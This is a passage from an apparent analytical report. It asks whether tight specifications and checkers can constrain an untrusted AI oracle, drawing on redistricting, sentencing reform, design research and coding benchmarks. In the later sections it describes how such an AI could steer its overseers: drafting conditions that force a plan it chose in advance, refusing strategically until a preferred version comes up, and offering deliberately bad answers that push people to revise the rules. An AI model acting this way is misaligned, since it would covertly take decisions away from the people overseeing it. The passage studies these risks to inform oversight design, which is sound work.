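Each criterion could then be a constraint, which every map has to meet, or an objective, on which more is always better. The program tends to only barely meet the constraints while optimizing the objectives. The team therefore made compactness both, since a minimum alone would probably have produced districts no more compact than those in the old map. The team also added a constraint to keep American Indian reservations whole wherever possible, although the law didn't require this. As a result, ten of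 the state's eleven tribes had their reservation within a single assembly district, while every rival map divided at least four reservations. This constraint also led the Wright Map to split more counties and towns than it needed to.

Other decisions concerned the search itself. A program that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a map that no small change improves, even if better maps exist. The team had to choose how often to accept a worse map, how far to explore before discarding the failures, and where to start again. At the end, people adjusted the boundaries by hand, because a person may quickly see a useful swap that the program would take a very long time to find. Matt Petering, an engineering professor, also used an algorithm to draw a map for the case, but he fixed the weight of each criterion in advance, and his map was very different.

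Even the numbering of the districts mattered, because Wisconsin's even-numbered senate districts vote in presidential years and its odd-numbered ones vote two years later. The numbers determined which senators would face the voters in 2024 and which would stay on from the old map. Of the 17 senators who held odd-numbered seats, 12 were Republicans. The team used a second algorithm to assign the numbers. According to a model by the team's expert, the Democrats could have won the senate in 2024 with 50.4% of the vote under the Wright Map, but would have needed 59% under the map proposed by the state's Democratic governor.

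### Compact districts and party advantage

The Wisconsin case also tested the idea that a map will be fair if its author pays no attention to politics. One group, the Johnson intervenors, submitted a map that they said was drawn to keep districts compact and counties and towns undivided, without regard to its effect on the parties. The court's consultants, Bernard Grofman and Jonathan Cervas, called it a partisan gerrymander. They estimated that it would remove less than a third of the Republican advantage in the old map, while the Wright Map and three others would each remove more than two thirds.

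Geography helps explain how this can happen. Wisconsin's Democrats are concentrated in Milwaukee and Madison. Suppose a state has five districts of 100 voters each, with 90 Democrats in a compact city district and 42 in each of the other four. The Democrats then have 258 of the 500 votes, or 52%, but win only one of the five seats. Grofman had already argued, in *Reformers politicians and the courts*, that districting without regard to political consequences is unlikely to be free of partisan bias.

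Compact maps don't have to produce this result, however. The governor's map was somewhat more compact than the Wright Map by several measures, and it was among the maps that removed most of the Republican advantage. Many compact maps are possible, and they differ in how much they favor each party. If a rule requires only compactness, the partisan effect depends on geography or on whoever picks among the compact maps.

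### The case for a public formula

Amunson and colleagues reject the idea of a neutral map but still defend measurable criteria. A court that can measure a map doesn't need to read the program that drew it or guess at the motives behind it. Their expert gave the consultants software that scored all the proposals in the same way, and the court refused a request to investigate how each side had drawn its map. A checker likewise lets someone test answers from an oracle they distrust. Both kinds of test can be gamed, and Amunson and colleagues concede that both parties may learn to draw maps that score well on every published criterion and still hide an advantage.

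Criteria can also affect the outcome without selecting the final map. The court never had to choose among the six proposals because the Republican legislature passed the governor's map first, apparently fearing that the court would pick the Wright Map. One Republican senator explained, "We chose to be stabbed, so we can live to fight another day." At the next election, the party's majority in the 99-seat assembly fell from 29 seats to 9.

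In Mexico, the published formula made the irregularities visible. Because every map had a score and the lowest was supposed to win, Trelles and colleagues could show that maps with worse scores had won in Nuevo León and elsewhere. If the committee had been free to choose whichever map it thought best, the same records would have shown only which map it chose. The researchers recommend keeping the algorithm and the parties' proposals, but publishing the software and data at the start, each proposal and its score as it arrives, and a reason for every change to the rules.

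## Does a tighter specification only move the choice to its author?

The council or owner asking the question can add conditions until only one answer is left. The oracle then has no discretion, but whoever wrote the conditions may have made the choice instead. For example, a legislature that tries several districting formulas and adopts the one it likes best has chosen the map before the computer draws it. Perhaps every tight specification works like that. A short counting argument seems to prove it, but the argument leaves out how much a choice can change when it passes from the oracle to the author of the conditions.

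### Counting the decisions

Suppose a town wants a library. Ten features are undecided, each with two options, such as one floor or two, brick or timber, and an entrance on the square or on the park. Every combination would be acceptable, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 valid plans, and choosing one takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 yes-or-no decisions. Each decision must come from the oracle, the specification or a tie-break.

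If the council requires a single floor, 512 plans remain and nine decisions are still open. In general, if the conditions cut N valid plans to M, then

log₂ N = log₂(N/M) + log₂ M.

The specification has settled log₂(N/M) decisions, and log₂ M are left for the oracle or the tie-break.

| Conditions that each halve the list | Plans left | Decisions settled by the specification | Decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
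| 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Real conditions rarely halve the list exactly. "No stairs" removes no plans once the council has asked for a single floor, while a condition that only one plan in 16 meets settles four decisions at once. The total is ten decisions in every case, so the selection still has to be made when the oracle loses its discretion.

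A tighter specification does not necessarily move all ten decisions to its author, because it can settle features that nobody chose. Suppose the council asks for the plan that is cheapest to build. That condition eliminates 1,023 of the 1,024 plans, but the council never decided on timber walls or a park entrance. Those followed from the price of timber and the slope of the land. If the author has to pick one of four respectable rules (cheapest to build, cheapest to run, quickest to build, most floor space), he can reach at most four plans, which gives him at most two bits of discretion instead of ten. The council could also toss a coin for each feature, which would settle the plan without anyone choosing it.

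Two bits of choice can still be valuable. If one of the four plans puts the entrance opposite the mayor's restaurant, the mayor will prefer the rule that selects that plan. An author who may write any condition keeps all ten bits, because he can list the ten features he wants.

### What changes when the choice moves

The council answers to voters and has to live with the library, while nobody knows what the oracle's goals are. Moving the choice to the specification's author helps if the author is more trustworthy than the oracle, but does harm if the author has interests of his own. Suppose the bakery's owner asks the dispatcher to write the specification. The dispatcher could require that cafés which bake their own cakes get their bread last. This sounds sensible, but the only café it applies to is his sister's rival, and even a perfectly honest oracle would have to carry out his grudge.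 An honest author may also know less about the case than the oracle does, just as legislators who fix a penalty have never met the defendant.

A written specification is also easier to inspect than a choice. People can read it and argue about it before anyone uses it, whereas an oracle's reasons for picking one valid plan over another are hidden or impossible to trust. In the early 1970s, the American judge Marvin Frankel similarly complained that judges could impose almost any sentence without explaining it, so nobody could tell whether they had a bad reason (Vance, 2009, *Displaced Discretion*). *Judicial Discretion Lit Review*, a collection of extracts from Washington State, quotes Ostrom and colleagues, who value sentencing guidelines partly because people can see where they fall short and correct them. But longer specifications are harder to inspect. A council can check ten conditions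 carefully, but probably not ten thousand, and people may not be able to tell from a condition's wording which plans it rules out.

Authors often write a specification before they know which answers it will allow. Vickrey wanted this for electoral maps, because someone who can't foresee the result can't rig it. But not knowing the result also makes it harder for an honest author to spot mistakes. Suppose the council requires a single floor to help people in wheelchairs, and the only plot big enough is on the edge of town, where no bus goes. The condition then keeps out the people it was meant to help. If the council had seen the plans first, it could have avoided this mistake, but it could also have written the specification to favour a friend.

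One rule can cover many cases. If 500 towns each leave ten features to an oracle, the oracle makes 5,000 decisions and can treat every town differently. A national author who picks one of the four rules for all 500 towns has two bits of discretion in total, and will struggle to find a rule that favours one mayor's restaurant. The author can also spend months on the choice. But a bad rule does damage in all 500 towns, and even a good one will suit some of them badly.

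### Rules for judges, and what prosecutors did

Criminal sentencing in the United States provides the closest evidence on who ends up making a choice when a rule takes it away from someone else. For most of the twentieth century, judges could impose any sentence within very wide limits, and similar offenders got very different sentences. From the late 1970s, many states and the federal government introduced *sentencing guidelines*, which recommend or require a range based mainly on the offence and the offender's record. Guidelines restrict the judge, but the prosecutor still decides which offence to charge and what to offer in return for a guilty plea.

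Many scholars expected discretion to move from judges to prosecutors. Vance and Oleson (2014), in *Displaced Discretion*, quote a comparison with hydraulic brakes, where fluid pushed down at one point bulges out at another. They also cite an early study from Indiana, where plea bargaining rose from 62.4% of cases to 78.4% after the state adopted more fixed sentences.

Minnesota was a good place to test the theory because its 1980 guidelines allowed judges to consider only the severity of the offence and the offender's record, set narrow sentencing ranges, and placed no limits on prosecutors. *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing* (Miethe, 1987) compared three samples of people convicted of felonies in eight counties: 1,273 from 1978, 1,369 from the first 18 months under the guidelines, and 1,738 from the following year.

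| Part of the plea agreement | 1978 | 1980–81 | 1981–82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charge dismissed | 33% | 32% | 39% |
| A charge reduced | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| A deal on the sentence | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Any of these | 76% | 65% | 75% |

Prosecutors did not bargain more often overall. The average severity of their initial charges also stayed about the same, at 3.84 on a ten-point scale before the guidelines and 4.05 and 3.97 afterwards. Some decline in sentence deals was to be expected because the guidelines largely fixed the prison term for about a fifth of offenders, which left little to negotiate.

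Miethe cared more about who benefited from bargaining than about how much of it there was. If prosecutors were undermining the reform, then race, sex, marital status and employment should have mattered more to their decisions than before. On the whole they did not, though there were exceptions in both directions. After the reform, unemployed offenders were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely than comparable employed ones to get a deal on the sentence, a gap that did not exist in 1978. But the extra disadvantage of 17.5 points that single, unemployed, non-white men had faced in 1978 disappeared.

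Miethe concluded that displacement is not inevitable, and suggested why. Prosecutors work with the same judges and defence lawyers every day, and they share ideas about the right penalty for a crime. The larger offices had at least informal policies on bargaining. Prosecutors may also have expected to be regulated next. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. Its samples also include only people with felony convictions, so they would miss any cases that prosecutors had started dropping entirely.

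### Counting bargains and weighing them

The District of Columbia adopted voluntary sentencing guidelines in June 2004. The recommended ranges covered the middle half of past prison sentences, and judges soon stayed within the guidelines in about 88% of cases. Vance and Oleson compared how often and how far prosecutors reduced or dropped charges before and after the change, and found modest differences, most not statistically significant.

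Vance's earlier dissertation on the same court, a study of 881 cases, contains a small example of an effect that the guidelines' drafters may not have foreseen. The share of drug cases that ended with a charge from a less severe group than the original charge rose from 53% to 68%. After talking to local lawyers, Vance suggests that this may have happened because the guidelines put attempted drug offences in the lowest group. But after adjusting for other features of the cases, he found no significant effect of the guidelines on charge bargaining.

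Counting bargains can miss a shift of power, because one bargain may save a defendant several years and another only a few days. *Weighing the Value of the Bargain* (Vance, Bushway and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimated how much charge bargaining affected sentence length, using 266 sentences from before the guidelines and 263 from after. The rate of bargaining had not changed, but its effect on sentences had grown slightly.

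The dissertation, which includes the same numbers of non-drug cases, compares the average sentence predicted from the charges prosecutors first filed with the average predicted from the charges at conviction. In non-drug cases, these averages were 17.40 and 17.19 months before the guidelines, and 13.62 and 13.31 months afterwards. Bargaining therefore shortened the predicted sentence by about six days before the reform and nine days after it. In drug cases, the reduction shrank from about five days to almost nothing. Little power, if any, therefore moved to prosecutors in Washington.

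### Mandatory minimums in the federal courts

The federal sentencing guidelines, which bound judges from 1987 to 2005, show how badly the people who write a rule can misjudge who will end up making a choice. Stith (2008), in *The Arc of the Pendulum*, writes that Frankel, whose ideas inspired the reform, either did not foresee that written rules could strengthen prosecutors or did not discuss it. The law's drafters did see the danger, and they wanted a new Sentencing Commission's rules, rather than prosecutors' charges, to determine the sentence. In Stith's view, the authority went to prosecutors anyway.

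The commission had told judges to consider what the offender actually did, including conduct the prosecutor had not charged. But judges usually learned the facts from the prosecution and defense, who had often agreed on a version of them as part of the plea bargain. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) cites a 1996 survey in which only 8% of judges said they looked beyond the agreed facts somewhat or very often. About three quarters of the judges and chief probation officers surveyed thought prosecutors had the most influence on the final sentence.

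Starr and Rehavi add that the guidelines increased prosecutors' power more than their discretion, which was already almost unlimited. Suppose a prosecutor can file either of two charges, and the judge may impose anything from one to ten years for either. The prosecutor's choice then settles very little. If a new rule fixes the sentence at two years for one charge and seven for the other, the prosecutor still has the same choice, but it now determines the sentence.

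Mandatory minimum sentences work much like this, and judges still had to impose them after the guidelines became advisory. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, give the example of a gun found in the car that took a burglar to the scene. If the prosecutor charges the burglar with carrying the gun in connection with a violent crime and wins a conviction, the judge must add at least five years. A lenient prosecutor can "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary.

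Rehavi and Starr followed 36,659 men from arrest to sentence. The men were arrested between the 2006 and 2008 fiscal years for offences such as fraud, violence and illegal possession of weapons. Black men received sentences about 9% longer than white men with similar arrest offences, criminal records and other characteristics. Black men's odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum were also 1.75 times as high, a difference of about five percentage points for an average defendant. That charging decision alone could explain more than half of the gap in sentences. Rehavi and Starr do not claim to have proved discrimination, because the cases may have differed in ways that the records don't show. The study shows how much depends on the prosecutor's choice of charge when the judge can't go below a minimum sentence, but it doesn't show that mandatory minimums changed how prosecutors choose,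 because it didn't compare their behaviour before and after those minimums existed.

In January 2005, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*, returning some choice to judges. If judges had been the main source of racial disparity, the gap should have widened. The Sentencing Commission reported that it grew from 5.5% to 23.3%, and later revised the latter figure to 19.5%. But the commission compared defendants with the same recommended sentence, which already reflects what prosecutors charged and negotiated. Starr and Rehavi compared people with similar arrests instead and found no increase. They are cautious about this result because the decision applied to every serious federal case at once, leaving no comparison group, and their method can identify only the decision's immediate effects.

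By contrast, a 2013 paper by Yang, quoted in *Judicial Discretion Lit Review*, found large increases in racial disparity after *Booker* and a change in how prosecutors used mandatory minimums. Some prosecutors said they had become less willing to forgo these charges because judges were imposing sentences far below the guidelines. If so, prosecutors responded to judges' new freedom by using mandatory minimums, the one tool that could still restrict it.

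### Why the results differ

These studies looked for displacement in different places. Miethe mostly measured how often prosecutors bargained and with whom, while the later study of Washington, D.C. measured what the bargains were worth. Rehavi and Starr began with arrests, so they could detect unequal treatment in the first charge. Research that begins with convictions cannot show whether a serious charge reflects a serious crime or a severe prosecutor.

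The rules also differed. In theory, prosecutors gain most where judges have little freedom and penalties are harsh. Vance describes a comparison by Piehl and Bushway, which found that bargaining was more common in Maryland, where guidelines were voluntary, but affected sentences more in Washington State, where the guidelines were stricter. The federal system had strict rules, harsh penalties and minimum sentences that prosecutors could trigger by choosing a charge. In the District of Columbia, judges could ignore the guidelines.

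Strictness doesn't explain everything, though. For the most serious class of felony, Minnesota's judges could choose sentences from 44 to 52 months in one example, and Ohio's from 36 to 120 months. Yet a study of more than 6,000 suspects in Ohio found that charge reductions became more common among defendants who pleaded guilty, while Miethe found no such increase in Minnesota. Four other measures in Ohio showed no significant change. Local habits, caseloads and the details of each law may matter as much as its strictness.

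The comparison with an AI answerer is imperfect. The judge corresponds to the answerer, because the guidelines restrict the judge's choice, and the sentencing commission corresponds to the specification author. The prosecutor describes the case to which the rule applies. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether commissions abused their power as authors, and are more useful as a warning about whoever supplies the facts. An oracle that does not choose where a clinic goes, but estimates the journey times on which the decision depends, has a role much like the prosecutor's.

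An AI may also lack the restraints that Miethe credits for Minnesota's success. A prosecutor has colleagues, a reputation and a career to protect, and will have to face the same judge again. We can't safely assume that an AI with unknown aims feels any such pressure. Prosecutors, like government buyers, are also many different people rather than a single decision-maker. Statistics can reveal a habit that affects thousands of defendants, but they would probably miss an AI that misbehaved in one important case.

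The AI's owner has one advantage over a sentencing reformer. Courts need someone to decide on charges, so prosecutors will always have some discretion. A council, by contrast, can decide in advance that its oracle will supply no facts and write no part of the specification, so the oracle can't make the choice at another stage.

### When the AI helps to write the specification

That separation is hard to maintain. Writing conditions for a library is tedious and an AI would be good at it, so the council might ask one for a draft and accept any condition that sounds sensible. Most of the ten features have a good argument on each side. An entrance on the square is easier to find, for example, but one on the park is quieter. The AI can propose ten conditions, each with a true and persuasive reason, that together leave only a plan it chose in advance. The oracle that later answers the question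 then has no discretion, and the checker confirms that the oracle's plan is the only valid one, but the AI made all ten decisions while drafting the conditions.

If the council settles seven features itself and takes advice on three, the adviser can steer it to at most eight plans. It is safer to ask the AI only to identify gaps in the specification, such as where the entrance should go, and let people fill them, though the AI would still influence which gaps they notice. Using one AI to write the specification and another to answer it helps only if the two have different goals. Separate copies of a capable system might share the same goal, as Christiano's critics pointed out about his genies.

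An oracle can also influence a specification that it had no part in writing, if people revise the specification whenever they get no answer. Suppose the council has seven versions in mind, each with a different canonical answer, and moves on to the next whenever the oracle reports failure. The oracle can refuse until the version it prefers comes up. It can therefore choose among eight outcomes, the seven plans or no plan, which gives it three bits of discretion. In general, k versions give it log₂(k + 1) bits, even though it can't choose which answer to give in any single round. If it is also allowed to explain its refusals, and the council rewrites the conditions to meet its objections, it can have far more influence.

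Sometimes a checker can prevent this. If the oracle reports that no plan meets the conditions, the council can demand a certificate that proves it and revise nothing without one. But the oracle may instead report that it searched and found nothing, and no certificate can show how hard it tried. The council could then treat the refusal as final, or limit the number of revisions. If the oracle can only answer or refuse, even 100 versions would give it only about 6.7 bits, less than the ten it would need to choose freely among the plans.

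The oracle could also steer the council with disappointing answers if the checker can confirm that a plan is valid but not that it is the canonical one. It could submit a valid plan with the entrance on the park, beside a dark alley. The alarmed council might then ban entrances on the park, which would eliminate half of the remaining plans, including many with no alley nearby. If the oracle wanted the entrance on the square, it would get its way without ever recommending it. Ten such rounds could settle all ten features while the council believed it had made every decision itself.

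A council could rule this out by forbidding any revision of the specification after it has seen a plan. It could not then correct a specification that was wrong from the start, and it might not recognise the mistake until it saw a plan.

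## Can people say what they want before they have seen the options?

The council that asked for a single floor did not foresee that this would push the library to the edge of town. Design theorists have argued since the 1970s that careful thought isn't enough to prevent such surprises, because people discover much of what they want by looking at possible answers. This is a problem for canonical answers, because the rule that picks one can use only what the specification already contains.

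### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber, Berkeley professors of design and city planning respectively, made the best-known version of the argument. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) divided problems into "tame" and "wicked" ones. Solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves is tame, because the goal is clear and so is whether somebody has reached it. Deciding where to build a motorway or how to reduce crime is wicked. "Wicked" here means "tricky" and implies no moral judgement.

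"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" lists ten properties of wicked problems, the first of which is that nobody can formulate one definitively. Someone who sets a chess problem can supply everything the solver needs to know. With a wicked problem, the information that matters depends on which solution you have in mind, so a complete description would require a list of every conceivable solution. In the paper's example, attributing poverty to a lack of skills suggests education as a remedy, so the planner needs to know about schools, while attributing it to bad health suggests medical care, so the planner needs to know about clinics.

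The same thing happens with the library. One councillor says that residents can't get hold of enough books, which suggests a bigger building with more shelves, or perhaps a van. Another says that children have nowhere quiet to do their homework, which suggests desks and evening opening, and might only require unlocking the school hall. Both are right, but whichever statement goes at the top of the specification will rule out many options that would have satisfied the other councillor, even before the oracle starts work.

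Several of the other properties of wicked problems also cause trouble for canonical answers. Wicked problems have no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Their solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and people with different interests will judge them differently. Nobody can list all the possible solutions, either. The library had 1,024 valid plans only because the example fixed ten features in advance. For a real library nobody knows N, so nobody can calculate how many bits of discretion the oracle has. A city also can't build a motorway to see how it works and then remove it.

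Rittel and Webber conclude that a single best answer is possible only for tame problems. They accept that software can find the optimum once somebody has defined the permitted plans, the constraints and the measure of performance. But they call defining these "the wicked part of the problem", and think it probably matters more than the search that follows. The campus study at Bochum fits this view. Its model correctly found the cheapest plan, but dozens of others suited each participant's priorities better.

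Rittel and Webber argue from examples, measure nothing, and overstate their case. They write, "To find the problem is thus the same thing as finding the solution", but a council that has settled on homework as the problem still has to decide how many desks to buy and where to put them. A useful description of a problem may not require every conceivable solution, even if a complete one would. Looking at just five plans can teach a council a lot about what it wants. Rittel and Webber also acknowledge that earlier planners had great success paving streets and building sewers, when people largely agreed on what was wrong. Whether a problem is wicked therefore depends partly on how much people disagree about it.

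### One part at a time

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, was more hopeful. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), published the same year as Rittel and Webber's paper but not in reply to it, he considered whether the computer programs of the time could in principle handle loosely defined problems. His first criterion for a well-structured problem is a checker, meaning a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. He argued that hardly any problem starts out well structured. People give it structure while preparing it for a solver, and they can do this one part at a time.

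Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a few facts, such as the size of the family and a budget. When the architect gets to the heating, he thinks of more requirements, such as keeping the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and he knows how fast the walls lose heat. Choosing a heating system is now a fairly ordinary technical problem, although nobody mentioned those numbers at the start. Simon calls such a project "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large".

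He found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed battleships about fifty years earlier. The First Sea Lord described the ship he wanted in general terms, such as its speed and armour. Specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and wiring then joined in, until about 14 departments had a say. Often the drawings were nearly complete before everyone could see that the requirements overlapped and the ship couldn't have the best of everything. The departments then met to agree on what to give up.

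Someone who distrusts an oracle could try this method by writing a small specification for each part and demanding a canonical answer to each. But the parts compete with one another. Simon notes that an architect who designs the front of a house before the floor plan will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms. Suppose the library's budget is £1 million, and the rule is to take the best option at each step that leaves enough money to finish the building.

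| Order of work | Front | Reading room |
|---|---|---|
| Front first | Stone, £400,000 | Small, £600,000 |
| Reading room first | Plain, £200,000 | Large, £800,000 |

The town could get a library with a handsome front or one with a large reading room, and either would cost £1 million. Every step has exactly one right answer, but the order of the steps determines which library the town gets, so whoever sets the order chooses the library.

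Simon also warns that a later step may break a requirement that an earlier one had met, and that some requirements may never come to mind. A checker can catch a broken requirement by testing the finished design against every condition again, but it can't test for a requirement nobody thought of. Simon's argument answers the claim that machines cannot work on such problems. It is little help to a council that has to write the whole specification before work begins, because in his account many of the requirements appear as a result of designing.

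### How designers treat a brief

Dorst and Cross (2001) observed this in *Creativity in the design process*. They gave nine industrial designers, each with at least five years' experience, two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train. The designers worked alone and thought aloud while cameras recorded them. Five design teachers then scored each design from 1 to 10 on creativity and four other aspects, and gave it a separate overall mark.

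None of the nine designers treated the brief as fixed. After 26 minutes, one wondered whether he could do away with the bins and make a hole in the floor. He then thought of the train's other waste system, its toilets, and was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the track. He decided to change that too, began to sketch a container that would suck in and compress the litter, and asked to discuss his reading of the assignment with the railway. His design got the highest score for creativity, 7.6, and the second-highest overall mark. The designer with the best overall mark, 7.0, first expanded his task from a bin to a whole system for removing litter, and later cut it back to save time.

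Dorst and Cross describe this as *co-evolution*. An idea for a solution changes how the designer sees the problem, and the new view of the problem suggests further solutions. The laboratory study had only nine participants, but Ball and Christensen (2019) reviewed the wider research in *Advancing an Understanding of Design Cognition and Design Metacognition* and found good evidence for co-evolution. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that it also occurs regularly in design teams. Cross adds in *Design Cognition* that designers don't usually begin by trying to define their problems rigorously.

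The brief did shape the results in one respect. Newspapers made up 40% of the litter, cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway wanted to recycle. All nine designers concluded that the train should collect newspapers separately, and all nine thought the idea was original. All 21 students who did the same exercise in an earlier study had also come up with it. The designs still differed, though. Some added a newspaper rack to the bin, while another put one at the end of each compartment.

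It is less clear that rewriting the brief leads to better work. Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, reanalysed the same nine sessions. Three designers who concentrated on understanding the problem they had been given averaged 5.2 for overall marks and 5.1 for creativity. Three others, who started generating solutions early and let the problem stay vague, averaged 4.6 and 5.9. Kruger and Cross concluded that focusing on the problem gave the best balance of the two. But each group had only three designers, and a single weak design accounts for the whole difference in overall marks.

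The designer who questioned the toilets also shows why it is hard to let an untrusted oracle work this way. He was useful because he changed the question and asked the client if he could. A human client can say no and move on. But an AI that can persuade its owner to change the question has far more influence than one that can only choose among valid answers.

### "Might" and "shall"

The wording of a brief could affect how much designers question it. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (*Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, 2019) tested this in two experiments, with 42 postgraduate students in Britain and 34 in Finland. All had at least a year's experience of software development. They had an hour to design a health and fitness app on paper from a list of 25 features, some of which were deliberately not well thought out.

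In both experiments, one group of designers received a list of "ideas", with wording such as "The system might measure calorie intake", and the other received the same list as "requirements", with "shall" in place of "might". In the second experiment, the requirements were also sorted into five levels of priority. Two judges scored each design from 1 to 5 for originality and practicality, without knowing which list the designer had seen.

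| Average score | Originality: "ideas" | Originality: "requirements" | Practicality: "ideas" | Practicality: "requirements" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.43 | 2.67 | 2.52 | 3.48 |
| Second experiment (with priorities) | 3.06 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 3.12 |

The differences are large for such a small change of wording. In the first experiment, 12 of the 21 "ideas" designs scored 4 or 5 for originality, but only one of the 21 "requirements" designs did. The researchers measured the effect with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "ideas" design scores higher than a randomly chosen "requirements" design, minus the chance that it scores lower. For originality, this was 49 percentage points in the first experiment and 43 in the second. For practicality, the "requirements" designs had the advantage, by 41 and 46 points. The samples were small, so the true effects could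 be much weaker or stronger. The range for originality in the first experiment is 13 to 74 points.

One of the researchers was a judge in the first experiment, but the second used outside judges and had similar results. Both experiments tested only one kind of app, and practising experts may be more sceptical of what a client gives them. To find out why the wording matters, Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues (2021) recorded the conversations of 21 pairs of designers (18 professionals and 24 students) for *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering*. The pairs tended to accept the requirements and priorities on the list and to reject newer ideas. But every pair had the "shall" version, so this study can't show that the wording was the cause.

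The gain in practicality counts in favour of firm requirements. A town that wants an ordinary library finished on time might be happy with a less original design. But a canonical answer needs a checker, and a checker can't treat a requirement as a suggestion. The council may care a lot about wheelchair access and have asked for timber walls only because somebody liked how they look. Unless the council specifies how much each requirement matters, the checker will reject an excellent brick design just as it would reject one without a ramp.

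### Too loose and too tight

Even a small request can be hard to specify correctly. The bakery sends Christmas cards to its customers. Last year Cal received two, because the list read Cal, Ana, Cal, Ben. The owner asks an oracle for a program that removes repeated names, then adds conditions to the request one at a time. Each row of the table includes the conditions from the rows above it.

| Condition added | Lists that pass | Result |
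|---|---|---|
| No name appears twice | Any list without repeats, even an empty one | Perhaps nobody gets a card |
| Every name on the old list appears | Ana, Ben and Cal, with or without extra names | Strangers may get cards |
| No other names appear | The three names in any of 6 orders | Everyone gets one card |
| Names stay in the order in which they first appeared | Cal, Ana, Ben | The checker rejects five good lists |
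| Names are in alphabetical order | None | There is no answer |

The first two specifications are too loose and the last two are too tight. The third is right, because the order in which the cards are posted doesn't matter. The owner could still write the fourth by accident, for example by testing the new program against the output of an old one that happened to keep the original order. Once she sees the finished list, she may also remember that Ana and Ben are married and would like one card between them. She hadn't mentioned households in any of her conditions because she had been thinking about names.

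Ordinary language makes this worse because a specification can have several meanings. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, gives the example of an instruction to protect privacy, which could forbid sharing conversations with outsiders or forbid recording them at all. If a specification has n terms with two meanings each, it has 2ⁿ possible readings. Ten such terms give 1,024 readings, so an oracle that may choose among them could regain up to ten bits of discretion that the text seemed to rule out. Young proves that deciding whether any reading satisfies all the conditions is NP-complete. With ten terms, a computer can try every reading, but this doesn't show which one the council meant.

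### What the coding tests accepted and rejected

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software tasks, taken from open-source projects, whose specifications people have tried to make fair. In each task, an AI reads a description of a fault and changes the code. The change counts as correct only if it passes tests that the AI never sees. These tests come from a human programmer's original repair, so they can contain that programmer's incidental choices.

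Experts had already screened these tasks for unfair tests, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500 out of 1,699. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second inspection, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In another 26, they checked for things that the description didn't mention.

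One task asks for a diagram tool to show the type labels in Python code. Its tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. A second task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two more that the original programmer fixed at the same time. OpenAI inspected the tasks most likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the set would be flawed, although three experts had approved each task.

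An AI can sometimes pass such a test by using information about what the author chose. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it got the option from the project's release notes. Similarly, if a council kept part of its specification secret, the oracle could produce the expected plan only by guessing or by finding out what the council had in mind, and the council presumably wouldn't want to reward either.

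The same benchmark is also too loose. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI systems released between 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would not have merged (added to the project) roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the fault. The systems had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these problems.

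That estimate already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also showed them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged, without revealing which changes were human. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some disagreement was likely, because they were working without their usual automatic checks and some of the faults were years old. Still, the result suggests that maintainers share no fixed standard for what they would merge, so a specification author could not simply copy one down and would have to settle many cases on which maintainers differ.

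METR found little sign that the tests were too strict. Maintainers reviewed changes that the tests had rejected in 27 tasks, and only one of those tasks involved a valid change. This contradicts OpenAI's result less than it seems to, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that its model kept failing. A test that requires a particular name also does no harm when the programmer happens to use that name.

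Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, has tried to write better specifications by asking the people who will judge the work. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from their own projects and defined what they would merge, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by the project's maintainer, which cover behaviour, style and the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

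Forty hours of work is justified for a test that many AI systems will take, but for a single small repair it would often be quicker to write the code. Grading by the criteria also still requires judgement. Cognition acknowledges that it is subjective and uses several rounds of review to keep it consistent. And the developers were describing good work in projects they already maintained, which is much easier than describing a good library for a town that has never had one.

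The problem is easier to solve for puzzles. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on tasks such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. This puzzle has 92 solutions on an ordinary board, and a test that recognised only one would mark the other 91 wrong. *BeyondBench* therefore uses a solver to list every valid answer and accepts any of them. In the researchers' own comparison, none of nine earlier benchmarks did this. The method works because a computer can list every arrangement of queens, whereas nobody can list every possible library, as Rittel and Webber pointed out.

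### Specifications that have lasted

In some fields, people can specify what they want before they see any options. A program that sorts numbers must return the numbers it received, each as often as it appeared, with none larger than the next. For any list, exactly one output meets these conditions, so programmers can use them to check every sorting program, however it works.

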